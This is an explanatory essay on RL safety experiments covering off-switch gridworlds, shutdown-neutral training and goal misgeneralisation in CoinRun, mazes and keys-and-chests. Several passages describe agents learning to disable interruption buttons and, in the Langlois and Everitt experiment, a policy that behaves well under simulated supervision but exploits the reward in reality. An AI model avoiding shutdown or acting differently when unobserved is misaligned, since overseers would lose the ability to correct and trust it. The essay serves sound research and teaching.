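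Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, was indifferent to the interruption. They ran 20 random seeds and discarded the worst-performing quarter to reduce noise, so the experiment shows what each algorithm learns when training goes well, but not how often that happens. The contrast is easy to miss in the scores because, as they note, pressing the button makes a difference of only 4 in their graphs, presumably from the extra steps of the detour.

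### Why one agent pressed the button

The two agents had the same reward and the same map, but they learned from interruptions differently, as a smaller example shows. An agent stands just in front of the interruption square, which is one step from a goal with a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and there is no penalty for moving. The agent can either step onto the square or first make a four-step detour to the button and back. If the environment holds the agent on the square, it gets no reward.

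Rainbow uses Q-learning, so its estimate for stepping onto the square moves towards the highest estimate among the actions available there, discounted by one step. The best action on the square is to walk on to the goal, which is worth 1. When the environment holds the agent in place, it replaces that action with another, such as pushing against a wall. The poor result then lowers the estimate for pushing against the wall, and the estimate for walking on stays at 1. Stepping onto the square therefore appears worth 0.9, while the detour is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the agent walks straight ahead and never learns to expect the interruption.

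Sarsa, another classic algorithm, uses the estimate for the action that the agent actually carries out next instead of the highest estimate. Half the time this action is walking on, worth 1, and half the time it is the forced action, worth 0, so stepping onto the square is worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The detour is worth more, so a Sarsa agent learns to press the button. It would not do so if the detour took seven steps or more.

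A2C also learns from what actually happens, because the rewards it collects include those from interrupted episodes. Pressing the button raises them.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had predicted much of this in their 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They proved that Q-learning ignores interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's choices, while ordinary Sarsa does not, and they designed a modified Sarsa that ignores them too. The prediction depends on which action the program records, so Leike and colleagues had to alter Rainbow to record the action that took place instead of the one it had proposed. Otherwise, the interruptions would have lowered Rainbow's estimate of the value of walking on, making the button attractive.

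Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about the best policy while following a different one. Sarsa and A2C are on-policy, because they learn about the policy they are following. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed that an on-policy method can also ignore interruptions, so this distinction does not explain why the algorithms respond to them differently. They split Sarsa into two versions, both on-policy. Empirical Sarsa learns from the action that took place, as in the example above. Virtual Sarsa uses an action freshly drawn from the agent's own policy, as though nobody could override the agent, and so ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does.

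They trained both versions in a slightly modified off-switch world, along with Q-learning and an evolution strategy, which judges whole policies by their scores. They also used a second world from the same suite, in which a flask of whisky on the way to the goal pays a small bonus but makes most of the agent's later moves random:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
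| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved as its designers would want in both worlds. An algorithm that ignores interruptions leaves the switch alone, but it also ignores how whisky impairs its control. Designers can get both right if they decide case by case what counts as an override. If the program records the drunken stumble as a result of the agent's chosen move, Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. By the same reasoning, a Q-learning agent would learn to avoid a shutdown that its program recorded as an ordinary event in the world, such as a door closing in front of it. Its indifference to being switched off therefore depends on the method of interrupting it and recording the result, and doesn't show a general willingness to be stopped.

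A third experiment by Langlois and Everitt tested a supervisor who simulates the agent before trusting it. The agent chooses between doing a task for real and doing it in simulation, and either way it can complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for completing the task is 2 for real and 0 in simulation, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 3 for real and 1 in simulation. If the agent chooses the real task, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

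Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to exploit it and were repeatedly caught. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa chose the simulation instead and exploited the task there. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which completes the task as intended in simulation and exploits it in reality. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs.

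Langlois and Everitt compare the last policy to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it can safely misbehave. The agent didn't need a concept of a supervisor to learn this, because its policy was a small table of preferences and the search kept the table that scored best. The two algorithms that ignored the supervisor earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because their failures exposed the flaw in the reward.

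These experiments also show a limit of Turner and colleagues' theorems, which assume that the agent's policy is optimal in the environment it actually faces. When someone can override the agent's actions, Q-learning instead converges on a policy that would be optimal if there were no overrides. The agent can therefore keep accepting interruptions that reduce its reward.

### Training agents to be neutral

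Elliott Thornley has pursued a remedy that doesn't depend on how the program records an interruption. In 2024 he proved a theorem about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. He assumed, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from later choices, and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

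In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent may take the request as evidence that carrying on would do harm, or may care about doing as people ask. Such an agent wouldn't need to be indifferent to shutdown in general. But this reply applies only to agents that understand requests, and gridworld agents don't.

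Thornley's proposal is to train agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer episode, while still preferring better results among episodes of the same length. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues reported tests with deep reinforcement learning agents in 2026, and applied the approach to language models as well. In their gridworlds, the agent collects coins before time runs out, and stepping on a button makes the episode longer. Thorstad describes the two measures they used. The first is

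Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's policy leads to an episode of length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the longer scores 0. The other measure is

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins in episodes of length l / the most any policy could expect in that length)

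The training reward encourages both. It depends on the coins collected as a share of the most available in an episode of that length, and it shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. A simplified version multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each earlier episode in which the agent chose the same length. If an agent collects every available coin over four episodes, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 3.4, by always choosing the longer length, and 1 + 0.9 + 1 + 0.9, or 3.8, by choosing each length twice.

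Agents trained this way came close to the maximum on both measures. Standard agents often learned to press the button whenever a longer episode offered more coins. Cullen and colleagues therefore removed the tendency to prolong the episode, at least in the worlds they tested.

Thorstad argues that neutral agents give up a lot of reward. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a two-step episode, or press the button and collect two coins in five steps. A neutral agent chooses each option half the time and averages 1.5 coins, while a standard agent collects 2. If the longer episode offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still choose the shorter one half the time and average 50.5. Its Usefulness score would be perfect in both cases, because the measure compares it only with other policies in episodes of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness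 in the ordinary sense. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, which the theorems were supposed to establish.

### How far the gridworlds test the theorems

In all of these gridworlds, the agents repeatedly encountered the switch or button during training. A2C learned to disable the interruption because higher rewards followed, just as an agent learns to fetch a key. The neutral agents learned not to favour longer episodes because they received less reward for doing so. Neither result depends on a theorem about most possible goals. The experiments confirm that agents can learn to avoid interruption when doing so increases their reward and their learning rule takes that increase into account.

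Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about an agent's first encounter with a switch. To test it, researchers would have to train agents without one, place them somewhere new, and see whether they took an action that led to shutdown. A good layout would have a junction with two exits, one to shutdown and one to a hall with a hundred rooms. An agent that chose an exit at random would avoid shutdown half the time, while an agent that pursued a randomly drawn goal would do so at least 99% of the time. If the junction instead had one exit to shutdown and n exits to separate rooms, the random agent would also avoid shutdown with probability n/(n + 1), exactly the theorem's lower bound, so meeting the bound would not show that an agent was pursuing a goal.

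The agent would also have to recognise where each exit led and remain competent in the new place, and the agents in these experiments might do neither. Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one square. Average scores fell to −78.5 for A2C and −72.5 for Rainbow, as agents ran straight into the lava or bumped into the same wall for an entire episode. This was a harsh test, because the agents had practised on only one layout. But agents that fail this way aren't competently pursuing any goal in the new world, so there is no point asking which goal they ended up with. Researchers have since tried language models in the same gridworlds, and these at least start with some knowledge of what a switch does.

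## Agents that pursue something other than the rewarded goal

The agents that ran into lava after researchers moved a bridge could no longer act competently or earn their reward. Other agents stay competent in a new environment but use their skills to pursue something that no longer earns reward. To study this, researchers train agents in an environment where the same behaviour achieves two goals, then test them in one where the goals require different behaviour.

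### Training where two goals coincide

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes the training environments that allow an agent to learn the wrong goal. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for reaching cheese in a maze, but the agent could instead learn the proxy goal of reaching the top left corner. A maze fails to distinguish the two goals if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the reward. This is true of a maze with the cheese in that corner, because the shortest route to one is also the shortest route to the other. An agent trained only on such mazes never loses reward by heading for the corner, however long it trains.

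Not every by-product of success can serve as a proxy. In the corridor with the key and the chest, an agent that cared only about keys could stop at square 3, where it would get no reward, so training discourages that goal. Training doesn't discourage a goal that values both keys and chests, because the best policy for that goal also fetches the key and opens the chest.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used this design in several video games. They trained each agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The variety matters because agents trained on only a few levels tend to memorise sequences of moves and fail when anything changes.

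### Telling a goal from a fixed rule

A later version of the paper gave the failure its present name, goal misgeneralisation. It also added the formal definition, which compares how probable a path would be if an agent with a goal produced it and if a fixed rule did. The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people can explain a system mechanically, as they usually do with planets, or by its beliefs and goals, as they usually do with animals. *Agents and Devices* defines a device as a mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent as a system described by what it optimises. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent, based only on its behaviour.

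Langosco and colleagues calculate the probability of a path τ for an agent as

p_agt(τ) = Σ η(R) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

The sum runs over the possible goals R, and η(R) is the weight given to each. The term p_ε(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take the path τ if it moved at random on a fraction ε of its steps. Averaging over ε accounts for agents that often move at random as well as those that rarely do. The probability for a device, p_dev(τ), has the same form, with fixed rules in place of goals.

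The check on a 20-by-20 grid used scripted paths instead of trained agents. Under the agent explanation, the possible goals were every accessible square and the target itself, wherever it was. Under the device explanation, movement could depend only on the kind of square ahead. If the reported logarithms are natural, the agent explanation made the efficient walk to the target's old location about 8 million times more probable than the device explanation did. The script for the memorised route moved at random unless it came across the route. The device explanation made that script's path more probable, but only by a factor of about 20.

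The result depends on which goals and devices the researchers include. Suppose a path runs 15 squares straight to the right and ends at a wall. A quarter of the possible devices step right whenever the square ahead is empty, so they would all take this path. Only about one in 400 possible goals is the square where the path ends, and most of the others would require a turn. The comparison would therefore favour a device over a goal, even though "keep going right" fairly describes the best-known case of goal misgeneralisation.

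### The coin and the cheese

Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the agent ordinarily has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right of the level. When they tested the agents on new levels with the coin in random positions, the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The agents still collected many coins by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated this training, used a baseline agent to estimate how many coins an agent would collect without seeking them. The baseline got the coin in 55.5% of levels, and the standard agent did only 3.6 percentage points better. From the raw success rate alone, the standard agent would have seemed to be looking for the coin most of the time.

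Shah and colleagues tested this more directly by training agents with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds, then making the coin invisible. The agents earned almost the same reward as before, so they cannot have been relying on seeing the coin. Varying the coin's position during training prevented the failure.

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Other researchers later studied the internals of this agent's network.

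Nothing in training showed the agents whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level, so it may seem unfair to call these outcomes failures. Koch and colleagues accept this, and argue that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. In a complex environment, many things are correlated with reward, and the designer may not notice all of them.

Describing such behaviour with a single goal can also oversimplify it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some agents reached the cheese in parts of the maze and missed it in others, so neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" describes them exactly.

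### The actor and the critic learned different things

In an ordinary CoinRun level, an agent whose goal is to reach the end behaves just like one whose goal is to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested the two goals separately and found that the agent's critic and actor differed. The critic gave a high value to the wall at the end of the level, which fits the goal of reaching the end. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor kept moving right and ran through it all 114 times it got there.

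An actor that was trying to reach the wall might still not stop there, because it never had a chance to learn to stop. In training, the coin stood at the end of the level and the episode ended when the agent touched it. Placing the end wall on the left would be a better test, because an agent that sought the wall would have to turn round.

Langosco and colleagues mapped how strongly each pixel affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out, and the coin, enemies and saws sometimes did too. They conclude from the maps only that the wall seems to matter more than the coin. This caution is sensible because similar maps badly misled people about the Breakout tunnel.

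The mismatch makes sense because the critic predicts future reward, while the actor chooses actions. With the discount factor of 0.999 used here, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99 when it is ten steps away and 0.82 when it is 200 steps away. The critic's prediction therefore has to reflect how close the end is, and the wall is a good indicator of that. The actor doesn't need information about the wall, because moving right is a good choice at both distances.

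Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that predicting value can require details of a level that the policy doesn't need. They trained PPO agents on 200 to 10,000 levels of various games and found that agents with less accurate critics tended to do better on new levels. The number of training levels could explain part of this correlation, since training on more levels makes values harder to predict and also helps agents do better on new ones.

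In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what the actor and critic learn when each has its own network. Compared with a shared network, the actor's network carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's carried 35% more. The actor's network carried 23% more information about which action the agent had taken between two successive observations, and the critic's carried 48% less. Langosco and colleagues' agent used a shared network with separate final layers, so these results don't directly explain its behaviour, but they make it less surprising that its actor and critic responded to different things.

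The critic is therefore an unreliable guide to what the agent will pursue. It shapes the actor during training, but a trained PPO agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

### Following the wrong partner

The proxy can also be another character's behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order. It learned to follow the partner, and to remember the order if the partner disappeared. It received no reward for following, although a separate training objective required it to predict where the partner was.

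The researchers then paired the agent with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed the partner and on average scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent could have detected the problem, because its observations included the reward it had just received. It steered well around the obstacles while following the partner, but got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down.

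Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal, meaning that it could learn to achieve that goal with far less training than a new agent would need. This agent could clearly navigate and imitate, but neither skill shows that it could work out the order by trial and error while a misleading partner moved around nearby. If it couldn't, it failed partly because it lacked the ability.

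The same doubt is stronger in another of their examples, where an agent earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down. The world holds up to ten trees, and the chance that a new one appears on a given step depends on how many are standing. It is about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.09 with one and one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously, and the world never resets.

At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward. It then became good enough to cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world, and received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to spare the last few trees, and later to chop mainly when at least seven were standing. Shah and colleagues interpret the collapse as a sign that the agent had learned the goal of chopping as fast as possible. But an agent trying to maximize its long-run reward would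 do the same if it had not yet learned how slowly an empty forest regrows.

### Shields with no monsters left

The agents described so far learned to seek a place, a direction or a companion. Shah and colleagues' gridworld with apples, shields and monsters is more relevant to sub-goals, because shields did help the agent get more reward. The grid starts with five of each. The agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 for each collision with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses nothing, and the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields are therefore useful only while there are monsters.

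The researchers trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then tested them for 200 steps. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early on. The agents trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields, and they gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Their observations covered the whole grid and so showed when no monsters were left.

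This is unusually good evidence that agents can keep pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, dropped the best and worst, and tested each of the others on 100 episodes. The agents trained on longer episodes served as a control and showed no sign of seeking shields once the monsters had gone. The agents trained on short episodes did seek shields, but they took fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. They seem to have learned a trade-off that was wrong for the new situation, rather than an overriding preference for shields.

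### Keys that open nothing

Matthew Barnett proposed a similar test in 2019, and Koch and colleagues built it from an existing maze game. In their Keys and Chests environment, an agent collects keys and opens chests by touching them. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes reversed this ratio, which made at least half the keys useless.

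In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the top right corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. It could spend the rest of the episode trying to reach them while chests remained unopened. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests.

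An agent can sometimes do better by picking up a key before it needs it. Suppose one key lies a step to the agent's left and another a step to its right, and two chests lie 11 and 12 steps to its right. If the agent takes both keys first, it opens the chests on its 13th and 14th steps. If it takes only the key on its right, it opens the first chest on its 11th step but must go back for the other key, so it opens the second on its 36th. With a discount factor of 0.999, the discounted return is 1.975 for the first plan and 1.956 for the second. A key is clearly surplus only when the agent already has one for every remaining chest.

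Even then, a detour reduces the agent's return only slightly unless the episode ends first. A chest five steps away is worth 0.996 to an agent with a key, and 0.957 if the agent first spends 40 steps collecting keys it can't use. An agent that is wrong about spare keys could therefore lose only 4% of the chest's value, and it loses more from chests it never opens.

Koch and colleagues describe what the agent routinely did, but they don't count how often this happened. The final version of their paper plots the agent's average reward, which was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. This difference is consistent with the agent neglecting chests, but a reward curve cannot show what it did instead.

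*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* fills part of this gap with a new version of the game. Its training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, and its test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent can open at most three chests in either. The researchers measured both the reward and the average number of keys the agents carried. Across training methods, agents that earned less in the test mazes tended to carry more keys. This is better than a description of one agent because it links the lost reward to surplus keys.

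However, a control group trained only in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests did poorly in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests. These agents had trained with more keys than they needed, so an excessive interest in keys is unlikely to explain their poor performance. Unfamiliar numbers of keys and chests may account for some of the drop in the original experiment too.

### Three explanations for the spare keys

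Koch and colleagues' description suggests that the agent acquired a new goal and sought keys for their own sake. The agent's success at finding keys in mazes it had never seen supports this, since it couldn't have been repeating a memorised route. The goal must also have included chests, because the agent opened some. But the agent also approached pictures of keys it already had, which wouldn't have helped it get more keys. It might have mistaken the pictures for real keys, in which case its goal would be closer to "reach things that look like keys".

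Another possibility is that the agent valued keys only for the chests they open, but relied on an outdated estimate of how many they would open. The number of chests it can still open is

min(keys held + keys left in the maze, chests left)

The training mazes always had fewer keys than chests, so the agent could correctly predict how many chests it could open by counting only the keys. In a test maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, this shortcut predicts ten openings when only three are possible. The critic would learn the shortcut easily, but the critic doesn't choose the agent's moves in the test, so this explanation works only if the actor learned the shortcut too.

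The behaviour might also be a habit triggered by the sight of a key. In training, approaching any visible key was nearly always a good move, so the network could have learned to do it regardless of what else was in the maze. This explanation fits the pictures well. The agent had no memory of earlier screens, so it could not have followed a stored plan, but this doesn't rule out the other explanations, because a network that sees the whole maze could work out where to go afresh at each step.

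Further training in mazes with spare keys would not show which of the three explanations is correct. If only chests earned a reward, the agent would probably learn to collect fewer spare keys in all three cases. Removing the chests would not help either, because the agent might chase keys for any of the three reasons.

A better test would give an agent with frozen weights two kinds of choice, in new mazes with more keys than chests. In one, the agent starts without a key and has two keys equally far away, one beside a chest and the other 20 steps from any chest. In the other, a single key lies four steps to the left, and three keys lie in a row that begins six steps to the right, with the chests equally far from both groups. The explanations predict different results:

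| Explanation | One key beside a chest, one far from any | One key nearby, three slightly further away |
|---|---|---|
| Keys have become a goal | No preference | Goes to the three keys first |
| The agent overestimates how many chests keys will open | Prefers the key beside the chest | Goes to the three keys first |
| The sight of a key triggers approach | No preference | Goes to the nearest key first |

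The experimenters would need to train the agents with a discount factor lower than 0.999. At 0.9, a key in hand is worth 1.00 if a chest is one step away and 0.14 if it is 20 steps away, so an agent that values keys for the sake of chests has a strong reason to prefer the key closer to a chest. At 0.999, the key 20 steps from a chest would still be worth 0.98, and the preference might be too weak to detect. The lower discount factor also suits the other choice, because if each key were worth 1 to the agent, collecting the three keys first would be worth 1.74 and starting with the nearest would be worth 1.42.

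Agents may well turn out to be mixtures, with a preference for keys near chests but also a tendency to grab the nearest one. Before calling any such pattern a goal, researchers should also check that it predicts other choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to do this. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then gave each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They fitted a score to each object so that the probability of choosing A over B was

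1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Under this formula, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should choose A over C about 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Their predictions were right about 90% of the time, even though the agents had trained with only one object in the maze at a time.

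The same method could show whether an agent ranks keys consistently against chests, empty boxes and unfamiliar objects, and whether the ranking changes once it holds enough keys. If keys kept their rank however many the agent held, that would be evidence against the idea that it pursued them only to open chests. The behavior could still be a habit, because a network that approached whatever looked most like a key would also make consistent choices.

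## What determines which goal an agent learns

If two goals require the same behaviour throughout training, the reward cannot determine which one an agent learns. The outcome is still often predictable. For example, CoinRun agents regularly learn to run right instead of going for the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn an unintended goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, either because it depends on simpler features of the observations or because the agent achieves it more often. Researchers have since studied how the learned goal depends on the training levels, the form of the agent's input, the random seed and the agent's earlier training.

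### A few revealing levels

An obvious remedy is to add some "revealing levels", in which the two goals require different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was in a random place. With just 2% of these levels, the agents ran past the coin much less often in the test levels, and larger shares helped further. The researchers separately counted how often agents died or got stuck, so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

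Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels made a large difference, even though it gave the agent only a weak incentive to seek the coin. An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into some of the randomly placed ones, so it loses less than 2% of the reward. But going to the coin also works in the other 98% of levels, so no level counteracts this incentive, and it can add up over 200 million steps of training.

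The maze agent relied on a proxy more persistently. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the corner had long since stopped predicting the cheese's location perfectly.

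A likely reason is that these levels distinguished the two goals, but an agent pursuing the wrong one lost little reward. If the cheese is always near the corner, an agent can head for the corner first and find the cheese a few steps later. With the discount factor of 0.999 used here, a four-step detour reduces the reward by 0.4%, whereas a CoinRun agent that misses the coin loses all of it. The amount of reward lost by pursuing the wrong goal therefore matters, as well as the number of levels in which any is lost.

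### Average reward and worst-case regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states this as a theorem. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of the training levels is revealing, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each revealing level, so its average return is within α of the best. If α is at most ε, training may therefore stop at this policy.

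For example, suppose that 1% of the training levels are revealing and that training gets within 2% of the best return. A policy that always heads for the corner is then within that margin. If 90% of the levels it is later run on are revealing, and pursuing the wrong goal loses at least half the return in each, it will lose at least 45% of the return overall. The theorem shows only that training can end this way, not how likely this is. That depends on what is easy for the network to learn.

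The study proposes training for a different objective, based on regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible return there:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. One can picture an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's current policy has the most regret. If the agent always goes to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until the agent learns to follow the cheese.

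The guarantee has a short proof. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level. Its average return is therefore within ε of the best possible on any mixture of those levels, including mixtures it never trained on. The proof doesn't depend on the share of revealing levels in the original training set.

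An adversary that minimises the agent's return can favour mazes where walls surround the cheese. The agent gets no reward in these mazes and can learn nothing from them. An adversary that maximises regret does not favour them, because no policy could do better there, so the agent's regret is zero. When the researchers tried minimising return, they found that under most training conditions about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored were impossible to solve, compared with 18% of ordinary corner mazes. The agents did badly even in the ordinary mazes.

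The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see everything that matters. If the cheese is behind one of two identical doors, any policy will have some regret in at least one of the two levels, and an equal amount of avoidable regret may remain elsewhere after training. The designers must also be able to generate levels that expose a wrong goal and reward the agent correctly in them. This is easy in a maze, but harder when nobody has thought of the situation that such a level would need to contain.

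### Regret training in practice

The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three gridworlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it usually lay on a dish, and touching the dish ended the episode even if the cheese was elsewhere. The third was their version of Keys and Chests, in which keys were usually scarce. They varied the share of revealing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained agents without any.

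The ordinary training method was domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed distribution. Two other methods, prioritised level replay and ACCEL, approximate minimax regret. Prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored levels, such as moving a wall, to create similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variations of a revealing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one.

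With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy in the corner mazes and in Keys and Chests unless at least about 10% of the levels were revealing. In the dish mazes, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked well in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment. The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer revealing levels because they found these rare levels and used them more often. In the corner mazes, all of them worked with 1%. The best combination was ACCEL with exact regret values, which worked in all three gridworlds even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

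The researchers calculated exact regret by computing the best route through every maze, which nobody could do for a complicated task. The practical alternative is to estimate regret by comparing the agent's current return with the highest return it has ever achieved in that level. If an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and currently opens one, this method estimates its regret as zero. In Keys and Chests, where an agent is unlikely to get a good result by chance in the revealing levels, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

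Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also find that current approximations of regret fail to identify challenging levels. They propose a measure that identifies them better and a way of building levels that gives the adversary more frequent feedback. Together these outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments.

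Regret-based training took about twice as long as ordinary training for the same number of learning steps, but extra time did not make ordinary training equally good. When one dish maze in 1,000 was revealing, ordinarily trained agents gradually improved after 200 million steps. When revealing mazes were rarer, these agents still did not perform as well after 1.5 billion steps as most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

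One experiment shows that the goal an agent learns depends on how the maze is encoded, as well as on the reward and the levels. The agent received each maze as a stack of grids, called channels, with one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The researchers had repeated the dish's position in six channels to make it more prominent. When they used a single channel for the dish, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few revealing levels. Adding dish channels made ordinary training much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents, even though the extra channels contained no new information.

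### Yellow gems and red lines

The same issue arises with colour and shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so its location could not serve as a proxy. They then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The agent appeared to have learned to seek a colour rather than a shape.

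Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this comparison. The game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Even when visible, the objects were only one to four pixels in size. The agent may often have chosen the gem because it could not see the line.

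They therefore built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, in which both objects were always visible. This cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. They tested each agent on 1,000 mazes, recording which object it chose and how many steps it took. Trained agents normally reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so a loss of competence was easy to spot. Agents stepped on an unwanted object by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

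Of the first 100 agents, which differed only in their random seeds, most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem. An agent that simply gave colour more weight than shape should have chosen the yellow gem in both tests.

The explanation seems to lie in how computers encode colour. The agent receives a picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

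| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent can find the yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. If it uses only the green channel, a green line looks exactly like its training goal, but a red line is invisible. It will choose the yellow gem over the red line because the gem is the only object it can see. The agent might therefore seem to prefer yellow when it is actually looking for lines.

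Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training 100 new agents on black backgrounds. When they offered these agents a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference. Agents that favoured the green line also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line, as the explanation predicts. Preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in preference between the gem and the red line. The black backgrounds also removed most of the earlier difference between the red-line and green-line tests, which the researchers attribute to the uneven mix of colours in the original textures.

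The colour channels do not fully explain the agents' preferences. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, but also preferred the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour. The researchers also trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where the goal was visible only in the red channel. Given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split about evenly. The researchers had expected them to choose the yellow line, because it looks the same as the goal in the red channel, and could not explain the result.

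### What a random seed can change

The random seed determined each network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on. Its effect was somewhat like drawing a goal at random from a short list of easily learned goals, whereas one theorem about shutdown assumes a draw from every goal that fits the training. The colour channel an agent came to rely on seems to have depended largely on luck, and made no difference to its success in training.

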